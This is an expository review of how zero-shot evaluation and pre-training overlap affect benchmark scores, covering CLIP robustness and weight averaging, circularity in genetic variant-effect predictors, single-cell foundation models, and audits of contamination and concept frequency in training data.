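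A second experiment removed language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. Fang and colleagues took a model pre-trained on 15 million Flickr images from YFCC without their captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

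The last two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. More than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names changed its effective robustness only when they lowered its accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Models trained with three contrastive methods on ImageNet images without captions showed little or no robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, which was more diverse for CLIP than for ImageNet models, is almost the only thing that matters for robustness, and that captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled. Their claim that other factors matter little is well supported. Their claim that diversity produces the robustness is open to Shi and colleagues' objection that a model trained on anything other than ImageNet looks robust when ImageNet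 is the reference. YFCC also differs from ImageNet in ways other than diversity, and studies of the pre-training data are needed to determine which images matter.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) avoided the reference problem by comparing average accuracy on shifted sets. Feuer and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million labelled images from four sources, restricted to 100 of ImageNet's classes. On those classes, it was about as accurate and as robust as CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images. One of the four sources was ImageNet itself, so the classifier was not zero-shot. However, Feuer and colleagues also cite Santurkar and colleagues (2022), who found that captions do help a model transfer to new tasks when the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent.

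Skipping fine-tuning therefore preserves only the robustness a model gained in pre-training. CLIP's robustness came from its pre-training images, and the zero-shot classifier left it intact. A model pre-trained on narrow data would have no such robustness to preserve, so there would be no special reason to trust its zero-shot scores.

### Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

If fine-tuning destroys something the zero-shot model had, it might be possible to put it back. Wortsman and colleagues found a very simple way, called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune the model, then average each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

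$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The model is the zero-shot one at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the intended use.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally gives a network no better than chance. Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two. When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models make different mistakes, and that the model with the larger margin between its top two classes tends to be more accurate on that kind of image. When the two disagree, the averaged model usually follows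 the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and the zero-shot one on most shifted sets.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 3.2 |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% | 12.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 17.6 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 9.9 |

The averaged model beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all five shifted sets and on ImageNet, where fine-tuning was meant to improve performance. On six further shifts, covering satellite pictures, wildlife cameras, CIFAR-10 copies and video, it scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model and lost at most 0.3 points on the original test sets.

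This refutes the idea that task-specific training must reduce general accuracy, but it does not refute the argument about bias. The last column roughly measures how far the ImageNet score overstates performance elsewhere, and it is still three times as large for the averaged model as for the zero-shot model. The averaged model is the better choice for use, but if only an ImageNet score is available, it gives a more accurate estimate of performance on other pictures for the zero-shot model.

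### Images unlike the pre-training data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ImageNet and its variants, which show everyday things common on the web. WILDS, a collection of datasets from practical applications, is a harder test. It includes FMoW, which has satellite images classified by land use, and iWildCam, which has animal photos taken by automatic cameras. Their shifted test sets contain images from places or cameras absent from the training data.

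Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, fine-tuned a small CLIP model on different fractions of the training data. The figures are accuracy for FMoW and macro-F1 (0 to 100) for iWildCam.

| Training data used | FMoW, familiar | FMoW, shifted | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 16.3 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
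| 3% | 40.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| All | 60.9 | 55.6 | 42.6 | 25.4 |

Training on three per cent of the labels more than doubled accuracy on the shifted satellite images and nearly tripled the score on images from unfamiliar cameras. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues chose the learning rate by its results on shifted data, which inflates the fine-tuned models' scores, but that can't plausibly account for a gain of 20 points. Full fine-tuning also beat linear probes on the shifted sets, the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' main result. This would make sense if CLIP's features are poor for such images, since Kumar and colleagues' theory applies only when the pre-trained features are good.

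The gap between scores on familiar and shifted data still grew with training, as it did on ImageNet. On iWildCam it went from −2.5 points with no labels to 17.2 points with all of them. The zero-shot score is less inflated than the fine-tuned score, but few people would want to use the zero-shot model.

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, show that the effect of fitting a classifier to CLIP depends on the kind of image. On ImageNet, fitting one with between 1 and 13 images per class lowered CLIP's average accuracy on shifted test sets from 57.4% to 27.5%. On Camelyon, where the task is to detect whether a piece of tissue contains a tumour, zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6% on scans from new hospitals, where guessing would score 50%. Fitting a classifier with a few thousand labelled scans raised CLIP's accuracy to 77.3%.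 DINO, which was pre-trained only on ImageNet's images, reached 84.3% with the same labels.

Weight averaging was the only method that improved CLIP's robustness on all three datasets, regardless of the amount of training data. But on Camelyon it did so with α set to 1, which in Wortsman and colleagues' formula keeps none of the zero-shot weights. This is reasonable because the zero-shot weights were not useful on that dataset.

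### Robust fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

The trade-off persists for ordinary fine-tuning. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) treats it as established and therefore leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have also applied weight averaging beyond image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses it on a related problem, in which a language model fine-tuned on worked solutions becomes accurate on its first attempt but its repeated attempts become less varied. Averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier version restored the variety and kept the accuracy.

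*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how far various methods move CLIP's weights during fine-tuning on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 38% of their original size, and weight averaging by 8%. Methods that moved them by more than 30% lost over 15% of the model's zero-shot accuracy. This fits the earlier results, in which the successful methods all keep the model near its starting point. However, a correlation across a handful of methods is not strong evidence of causation.

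The paper's own method, GRACE, also stays close, at 9%. It trains only small added matrices, favours solutions whose accuracy survives small changes to the weights, and penalises changes in the features when someone tampers with the image. It includes this penalty because weight averaging gives no protection against deliberate attacks. In one of the paper's tests, where an attacker altered the pixels slightly to cause errors, a weight-averaged model scored 0% and GRACE scored 22.4%.

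GRACE raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.8 points and left accuracy on the shifted sets at 57.0%, compared with 57.4% for zero-shot CLIP. This is a success for robust fine-tuning, since the model gained on one dataset and lost almost nothing on the others. But as a measurement it has the same problem as CLIP's linear probe in 2021, because the benchmark score rose without any improvement on other pictures of the same things.

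## Benchmark studies in genetics and cell biology

A second dataset on which to check a fine-tuned model is harder to find in biology than in fields that use photographs or social-media posts, which are plentiful. Deciding whether a genetic variant causes disease takes evidence from patients or laboratory experiments, so the people who build prediction tools and the people who test them draw on the same few databases. Researchers who measure individual cells often have no labels, because they are trying to find out which types of cell a tissue contains.

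### Circular tests of variant predictors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a missense variant is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid with another. Some missense variants are pathogenic (they cause disease), and others are benign. The public database ClinVar collects classifications of these variants, but many are inconclusive. Livesey and Marsh (2026), in *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree*, report that 57% of the single-letter DNA changes they could match to a standard protein were still of uncertain significance in December 2024.

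Hundreds of computer programs predict whether unclassified genetic variants are pathogenic or benign. Most train on ClinVar or similar databases, and evaluators have usually tested them on the same databases. In 2015, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues described two ways this inflates scores. In variant-level circularity, the same variants appear in the training and test sets, so a predictor can reproduce the labels it was trained on. In gene-level circularity, the test variants are new but come from genes in the training set. If nearly all of a gene's labelled variants are pathogenic, or nearly all are benign, a predictor can score well by giving every variant in that gene its most common label.

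Suppose two genes have 100 labelled variants each, with 95 pathogenic in the first gene and 5 in the second. A model that calls every variant in the first gene pathogenic and every variant in the second benign is right 95% of the time, but it is useless to a doctor who needs to tell harmful variants from benign ones within either gene. Evaluators often measure predictors by AUROC, the chance that a random pathogenic variant gets a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. This model's AUROC is 0.95 across both genes but 0.5, the same as guessing, within each gene.

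Splitting the variants at random would not reveal the problem, because both halves would contain the same genes with unbalanced labels. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to group proteins whose sequences are more than 50% similar and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. Another is to calculate accuracy separately for each gene.

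The effect shows up in real predictors. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* (2024) tested several predictors on genes with only one kind of label and on genes with both, using a scale on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FATHMM, an older predictor, scored 0.327 on the one-label genes and 0.183 on the mixed ones. VariPred, which also trains on clinical labels but takes its input from a protein language model, scored highest on the mixed genes, at 0.466. Training on labels evidently doesn't force a predictor to rely on recognising genes.

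Labels can also leak into a test indirectly. Clinical guidelines treat a variant as benign if its frequency in a reference population exceeds 5%, so a predictor that takes frequency as an input uses some of the same information as the labels. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (2025) excluded variants that the main databases had labelled before a cut-off date, but warns that clinicians may have consulted some of the predictors when they labelled the newer ones. This could inflate the measured performance of even a predictor that never trained on clinical labels, since the outputs of leading predictors tend to agree.

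### Scoring a variant without clinical labels

A protein language model learns from protein sequences roughly as a text model learns from sentences. During pre-training, the developers hide some of the amino acids in each sequence, and the model predicts them from the rest. In *Language models enable zero-shot prediction of the effects of mutations*, Meier, Rao and colleagues (2021) trained a model, ESM-1v, on 98 million sequences from across evolution. They gave the model no information about diseases or the effects of mutations.

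To score a variant, they hide the affected position and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the new and the original amino acid:

$$\text{score} = \ln p(\text{new} \mid \text{rest}) - \ln p(\text{original} \mid \text{rest})$$

Suppose the original amino acid is leucine, and the model gives leucine a probability of 0.60, valine 0.15 and proline 0.0003. Replacing leucine with valine scores ln(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and replacing it with proline scores ln(0.0003/0.60), or about −7.6. If a variant changes several positions, its score is the sum of their scores. The method works because natural selection tends to remove damaging mutations, so an amino acid that rarely appears in similar surroundings is more likely to do harm.

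The score ranks variants, but a yes-or-no answer also requires a cut-off. *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model* (Brandes, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used a cut-off of −7.5 for a related model, ESM1b. At that score, the original amino acid is about 1,800 times as probable as the new one. The cut-off correctly classified 81% of pathogenic variants and 82% of benign ones in each of two collections. At this cut-off, the change to proline would count as harmful and the change to valine would not.

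ESM-1v is zero-shot in the sense that it was not trained on the effects of mutations, but its pre-training sequences may include relatives of the proteins in the tests. For this reason, Meier and colleagues state that they are not claiming out-of-distribution generalisation.

Relying on evolution also causes its own mistakes. The A53T variant of the protein α-synuclein replaces alanine with threonine and is a well-known cause of Parkinson's disease. Livesey and Marsh found that five leading predictors that use no human clinical or population data all rated it as relatively harmless. In 1,051 related sequences, threonine occurs at that position 401 times and alanine only 84 times. If a model's probabilities matched those counts, the variant would score ln(401/84), or about +1.6, so the model would rate the disease-causing version as more probable than the healthy one. Livesey and Marsh suggest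 that the variant may do its damage after people have had children, when natural selection has little effect. Predictors trained on clinical labels came closer to the right answer, though their predictions were still uncertain.

### Laboratory measurements as a separate test

Training a predictor without clinical labels is not enough to make its comparison with label-trained predictors fair. One option is to exclude the label-trained predictors. Brandes and colleagues compared 46 predictors on clinical data, but only 19 remained after they excluded those that had used clinical labels or population frequencies, directly or through another predictor.

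Livesey and Marsh kept the label-trained predictors but tested them against data from deep mutational scanning, in which experimenters make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, for example by how fast cells carrying it grow. For each protein separately, they calculated how closely each predictor's ranking of the variants matched the laboratory ranking, so a predictor's score could not improve just from identifying the gene.

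*Using deep mutational scanning to benchmark variant effect predictors* (2020) compared 46 predictors. DeepSequence, which learns from related protein sequences without clinical labels, clearly performed best. The follow-up, *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning* (2023), compared 55 predictors and ranked ESM-1v first.

The latest ranking, in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025), covers 97 predictors and 207,460 variants of 36 human proteins. Livesey and Marsh removed every variant found in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large database of variants in the general population. Because many predictors score only some variants, they compared predictors two at a time, on the variants both had scored, and ranked each predictor by how often it won.

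CPT-1 came first, with an average win rate of 92.8%, and Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense came second, with 90.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither is strictly zero-shot. CPT-1 was trained on laboratory measurements from five proteins, which Livesey and Marsh left out when testing it, and AlphaMissense was trained on how common variants are in humans and other primates. ESCOTT, which came third, uses evolutionary and structural information and was not trained on either kind of data. The best predictor trained on clinical labels was VARITY_R, in ninth place.

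Livesey and Marsh then ran a conventional test, using pathogenic variants from ClinVar and presumed benign ones from gnomAD in 819 proteins. They again scored each protein separately, which prevents gene-level circularity, but deliberately kept variants that the predictors had trained on. SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, rose from 13th and 18th place in the laboratory ranking to first and second. No predictor built without human clinical or population data made the top ten.

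| Data used to build the predictor | Predictors in the laboratory test | Proteins on which one of them did best | Correlation between laboratory and clinical win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical labels | 53 | 7 | 0.839 |
| Population data, but no clinical labels | 6 | 9 | 0.994 |
| Neither | 38 | 20 | 0.978 |

For predictors that used neither kind of data, the laboratory win rate almost determines the clinical one. Most of the label-trained predictors do better on the clinical test than this relationship suggests, and Livesey and Marsh attribute the excess mainly to circularity. They doubt that these predictors instead learned something about disease that laboratory tests do not measure, because the two VARITY models, which were trained on clinical labels but with great care to limit circularity, show no such excess. That is good evidence, though it comes from only two closely related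 models.

Using clinical labels does not in itself make a predictor worse. *Benchmarking of variant pathogenicity prediction methods using a population genetics approach* (2025) evaluated predictors without disease labels by checking which variants appear only once in the population, since natural selection keeps harmful variants rare. CADD and REVEL, which both use clinical labels directly or indirectly, were the best of the commonly used predictors at separating extremely harmful variants from moderately harmful ones.

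Laboratory measurements are also an imperfect standard for judging predictors. An experiment that measures a protein's stability can miss a variant that leaves the protein stable but stops it working. For proteins tested in several experiments, Livesey and Marsh found that the experiments' results had an average correlation of only 0.61. Ten leading predictors had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another, but only 0.43 with the experiments. Predictors that use the same evolutionary information probably share many of their errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

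Developers have also begun to tune their models on laboratory data. Meier and colleagues used 10 of their 41 laboratory datasets to make design choices for ESM-1v and reserved the other 31 for testing. Over all 41, its average correlation with the measurements was 0.509, slightly below DeepSequence's 0.520. On the 31 reserved datasets, ESM-1v scored 0.482 and DeepSequence 0.506, so the gap was about twice as large. The difference is small, but it suggests that choosing a model by its benchmark results can slightly inflate a zero-shot predictor's score. As more developers do this, the laboratory benchmark could gradually develop the bias it was meant to avoid.

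### Single-cell models without fine-tuning

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Several groups have pre-trained large models on such data, hoping the models would learn general facts about biology. Geneformer was trained on 27.4 million human cells. It receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity and learns to predict genes hidden from the list. The main version of scGPT was trained on 33 million cells and learns to predict hidden activity levels, which are sorted into 50 bins. Both models produce an embedding for each cell, and their developers reported strong results after fine-tuning.

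Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested the models' embeddings without fine-tuning because biologists exploring a new tissue may have no cell labels to fine-tune on. They also wanted to know whether pre-training had taught the models anything transferable, since earlier work on proteins had found that pre-trained models can improve with further training for trivial reasons.

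They used five datasets of human cells, from tissues and measuring techniques similar to those in pre-training, which should have favoured the models.

| Dataset | Contents | Reported overlap with pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | About 16,000 cells from five sources | Part of it, for Geneformer |
| PBMC (12k) | Blood cells | None |
| PBMC (95k) | Blood cells | None |
| Immune | About 330,000 immune cells from several tissues | All of it, for scGPT |
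| Tabula Sapiens | Cells from many organs | All of it, for scGPT |

The main test is clustering rather than classification. It measures whether cells of the same known type lie close together in the embedding and apart from other types. Kedzierska and colleagues compared the models with three simpler methods. The most basic uses no neural network and keeps only the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most. The other two, Harmony and scVI, adjust to each dataset without using its cell-type labels.

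Overall, both large models did worse than all three methods at separating cell types across the five datasets. scGPT did better than all three on PBMC (12k), but scored below both Harmony and scVI on the other four. Including a dataset in pre-training did not reliably improve either model's performance on it.

A second test measured how well each method removes batch effects, which are differences between groups of cells caused by equipment or donors rather than cell type. Simply selecting variable genes gave the best scores, and Geneformer was usually last. Batch effects accounted for a larger share of the variation in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. scGPT did better than Harmony on Tabula Sapiens and better than scVI on the Immune data. Its training data included both datasets, so Kedzierska and colleagues could not tell whether it had learned a general skill.

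The comparison was somewhat uneven because Harmony and scVI were fitted to each test dataset and given its batch labels, while the large models were not. Kedzierska and colleagues defend this as realistic because laboratories can train a small model more easily than they can fine-tune a large one. Selecting variable genes also uses the test dataset, but it involves so little learning that performing worse than it is a serious failure for a model pre-trained on tens of millions of cells.

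Kedzierska and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned their pre-training task. They had each model reproduce a cell's activity levels or rankings from data with nothing hidden. Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the same average value whatever the true level, and had larger errors than a baseline that always predicts the mean. Its predictions were only slightly better with the embedding. Geneformer's median correlation with the true rankings was 0.56.

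Pre-trained scGPT usually separated cell types better than the same network with random weights. But the version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than the one trained on 10.3 million blood and bone-marrow cells, even on other tissues.

### Replies from single-cell researchers

One objection to zero-shot evaluation is that developers intend these models to be fine-tuned. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026), a review, describes pre-training a model and then fine-tuning it for tasks such as cell classification. If a laboratory has labels and plans to fine-tune on them, a zero-shot score does not measure the model it would use in practice.

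This does not answer the criticism about exploratory work, where there are no labels, and Geneformer's developers have made zero-shot claims themselves. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, a collection of interviews, Christina Theodoris says that Geneformer improved predictions both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. Theodoris cites the zero-shot discovery of a new gene regulator in heart muscle cells, which the team confirmed in the laboratory. Finding a regulator is a different task from clustering, so Geneformer could be useful for it and still cluster poorly.

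Later comparisons partly support both sides. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (2026) also found that single-cell models rarely beat strong traditional methods zero-shot. Selecting 2,000 variable genes and then applying a standard simplification of the data often worked better. But with just one labelled cell per type, many of the models beat raw gene activity. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (2026) placed scGPT and Geneformer in the top three of eleven such models for performance and ease of use. That ranking compares the large models only with one another, so simpler methods could still beat them all.

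An embedding can cluster badly and still be useful with a few labels. In a hypothetical example, an embedding gives each cell two numbers. The first differs by 10 between laboratories, and the second differs by 1 between cell types. Clustering by distance groups the cells by laboratory, but a classifier trained on a few labelled cells from each laboratory can learn to ignore the first number and separate the types perfectly. Kedzierska and colleagues' clustering test therefore shows that pre-training did not make information about cell types prominent enough to use without labels, which a biologist exploring a new tissue would not have. The test can't show that the models learned nothing about cell types.

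Zero-shot testing of the single-cell models revealed weak pre-training, which Radford and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning could hide. The results do not show that the models' fine-tuned scores were inflated, because Kedzierska and colleagues did not test fine-tuned versions on new data. In variant prediction, scores were inflated for predictors trained on clinical labels. Predictors without this training could not benefit from memorized labels, and their ranking barely changed between the clinical and laboratory tests.

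## Audits of what models saw in pre-training

Nobody fine-tunes a zero-shot model on the benchmark, but its millions of pre-training examples may include some of the benchmark's contents. This overlap can take several forms. Suppose a benchmark of pencil sketches includes one of a lighthouse.

| What the pre-training data shares with the benchmark | In the case of the lighthouse |
|---|---|
| The same example | A copy of that sketch |
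| The same style | Pencil sketches of other things |
| The same concept | Photographs of lighthouses |
| The same task | Practice at choosing an object's name from a list |

A copy of a test sketch in the pre-training data is contamination in the usual sense, and it makes the score a poor predictor of performance on other sketches. Other kinds of overlap are harder to judge. Most users would want a model to know what a lighthouse looks like, but a score that depends on such knowledge will overstate how well the model handles objects or styles rare in pre-training.

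### Copies of test images

Radford and colleagues audited CLIP after training it. Deleting all copies of test images beforehand would have required knowing every dataset on which anyone might later test CLIP, and each new benchmark would have meant an expensive retraining. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 evaluation datasets, inspected the matches by eye, and set a similarity threshold for each dataset. This divided each dataset into an "overlap" part, containing images with a close match in the training data, and a "clean" part, containing the rest. They estimated how much the overlap inflated CLIP's accuracy by subtracting its accuracy on the clean part from its accuracy on the whole dataset.

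The overlap was small, with a median of 2.2% and none in nine datasets. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of datasets tested. The largest inflation was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs labelled by species, where 12.1% of the images had a match.

These figures also show how much seeing an image helped. If a share *p* of the dataset overlaps, then

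$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = p\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

so CLIP was 0.6/0.121, or about 5 points, more accurate on the Birdsnap images it had seen. On Country211, where the task is to name the country in which someone took a photograph, 21.5% of the images overlapped but the inflation was only 0.2 points, which works out at less than one point per seen image. Radford and colleagues looked at the captions of the duplicates and found that they often did not mention the location. A copy of a test image helps little if the answer doesn't come with it.

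Such a small overlap could not have raised scores much, even with perfect memorisation. If a model is 76% accurate on images it has not seen and gets every image it has seen right, an overlap of 2.2% adds only about half a point to its score.

Radford and colleagues could not check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images, though. If it found only half of the copies in Birdsnap, some of the "clean" images were not clean, and the true inflation would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.6. The overlapping images may also be easier or harder than the rest, which can hide inflation as easily as it can create a false appearance of it. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips of human actions, many of the "overlaps" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlapping part.

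Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model without the suspect images. They used LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training split contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. For ImageNet's own test images, the figures were 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training split. By this measure, the ordinary fine-tuned test on ImageNet is more contaminated than the zero-shot one.

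A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 69% of sketches correctly when LAION contained a near-copy, but only 35% when it contained nothing similar. This doesn't prove that the copies helped, because simple, popular drawings may be both easier to recognise and more widely copied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images as follows:

1. They thinned LAION to 200 million images by removing repeats.
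2. They added ImageNet's training images, each with the caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name.
3. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training split.
4. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
5. They trained a new CLIP model on what remained.

The new training set was then no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. The table shows the result of filtering for six test sets at once, which removed about 12 million images.

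| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 200 million images | 62.1% | 54.2% | 48.6% | 72.6% | 21.7% | 44.8% |
| The same, plus ImageNet's training split | 68.7% | 59.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, minus the similar images | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

CLIP's accuracy fell by six points on sketches and five on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons, but hardly changed on the other sets. When the researchers removed only the images similar to ImageNet-Sketch, the model still scored 44.8% on that set. Going by the usual trend, an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

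In the table's first two rows, adding ImageNet's training split raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNetV2, compared with an average of 0.7 on the other four sets. The split made up only about 0.6% of the combined data. CLIP's linear probe had shown a similar pattern. A benchmark's labelled training images can therefore bring the bias of fine-tuning into pre-training, even if no test images leak. If a web crawl had collected those images with their class names, the model's score would still be reported as zero-shot.

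Developers could even tailor the data to a benchmark without including any of its images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded the LAION images that were least similar to six test sets. A model trained on the remaining 100 million images roughly matched one trained on all 200 million. The discarded half had contributed almost nothing to these scores, though it may have helped with tasks that the benchmarks don't cover.

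### Pictures in the same style

CLIP can perform poorly on a style of image that is nearly absent from its pre-training data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it scored 88%, worse than a simple linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. It reads printed text on a screen well, and such text is common online, but when Radford and colleagues searched its training data, they found almost no images that resembled MNIST's digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation. It relies on its training data being varied enough to make nearly everything familiar, which they called a naive assumption.

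Removing near-copies of sketches doesn't test for this, because it leaves all the other sketches in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the pruned data from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures, which it calls renditions. To remove the whole style, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was visible. They trained classifiers on most of these labels, ran them on the 200 million images, and kept only the images that were classified with high confidence. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

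They then trained CLIP models on equally large datasets with and without renditions. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, after they removed pictures in the wrong style from each test set.

| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
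| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when there were none in training, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. The ratio was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there's no sign that more photographs would close the gap. The model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as the others on new sets of photographs, but much less on renditions.

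This changes how to interpret CLIP's 60.2% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, one of its most impressive results in 2021. Earlier experiments had traced CLIP's robustness to its diverse training images. For drawings, that diversity largely means that the training images included drawings. An ImageNet classifier is trained on hardly any, so the test was less familiar to it than to CLIP.

Whether CLIP's training on sketches biases its zero-shot score depends on the task. The score is a fair guide to how well CLIP recognises sketches of the kind people post online, because its training on such sketches is useful there. But researchers studying robustness usually use ImageNet-Sketch to represent *any* new style, and for that purpose the score is much too optimistic, and they would have reached a different conclusion with MNIST.

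The overlap in style need not be exact. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs plus various combinations of clip art, paintings, infographics, quick doodles and sketches. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
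|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the other classes on the test's list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of things not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of all the classes, including those tested | 44.3% |

Training on clip art and paintings, but no sketches, closed about 40% of the gap between the worst and best results. Adding sketches of unrelated things closed 70% of it, but adding sketches of some of the test classes slightly lowered accuracy on the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to assume that any sketch shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. The result for unrelated things supports this, since the assumption does no harm when those classes are not among the possible answers.

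Kempf and colleagues think this kind of recombination could explain why the 2023 pruning did so little damage. Even after every close match for a sketch of a dog is removed from its training data, a model can still learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. But recombination has limits, since one model tested on quick doodles scored 50.7% for classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% for the rest. These experiments used about 0.5 million to 10 million training images, far fewer than CLIP had, so larger models may recombine better.

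### How often a concept appears

A benchmark can also favour a model by testing concepts that are common in its pre-training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) lists 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets and counts how often each appears in five pre-training datasets. An image counts if its caption contains the concept's name and an automatic tagger also finds the concept in the picture. The paper then compares these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

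Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For classification, this means

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of images})$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. In a made-up case, a model is 40% accurate on concepts with 1,000 training images and 50% accurate on those with 10,000. Reaching 60% would then take 100,000 images, and reaching 70% would take a million. Each further 10 points costs ten times as much data as the last.

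Common concepts also tend to have more near-copies of test images in the training data, which could have produced the straight-line trend. Udandarao and colleagues checked this by removing the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets and retraining. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with a different mix of concepts.

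They then collected 130,000 test images of 290 concepts that were rare in all the pre-training datasets, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and named the collection "Let It Wag!". Forty CLIP models did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap seemed to shrink as models got larger. ImageNet is an especially favourable test for CLIP because OpenAI's search terms for CLIP's training images included ImageNet's classes.

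Some of this gap probably has other causes. Rare concepts are often specialised, and a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from its relatives however many pictures of it a model has seen. The trend line also averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, which hides the variation within each group, so count may be a poor predictor for a single concept even though it is a good one for groups.

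*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy on each ImageNet class with the number of training images for that class. The correlation was weaker for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers trained on unbalanced data, and it weakened further as the training set grew. Wen and colleagues attribute part of this to CLIP's training method. An ordinary classifier chooses among all the classes at every training step, so rare classes always compete with common ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch, where many common classes are absent. When they gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes to choose from at each step, it also became less biased towards common classes.

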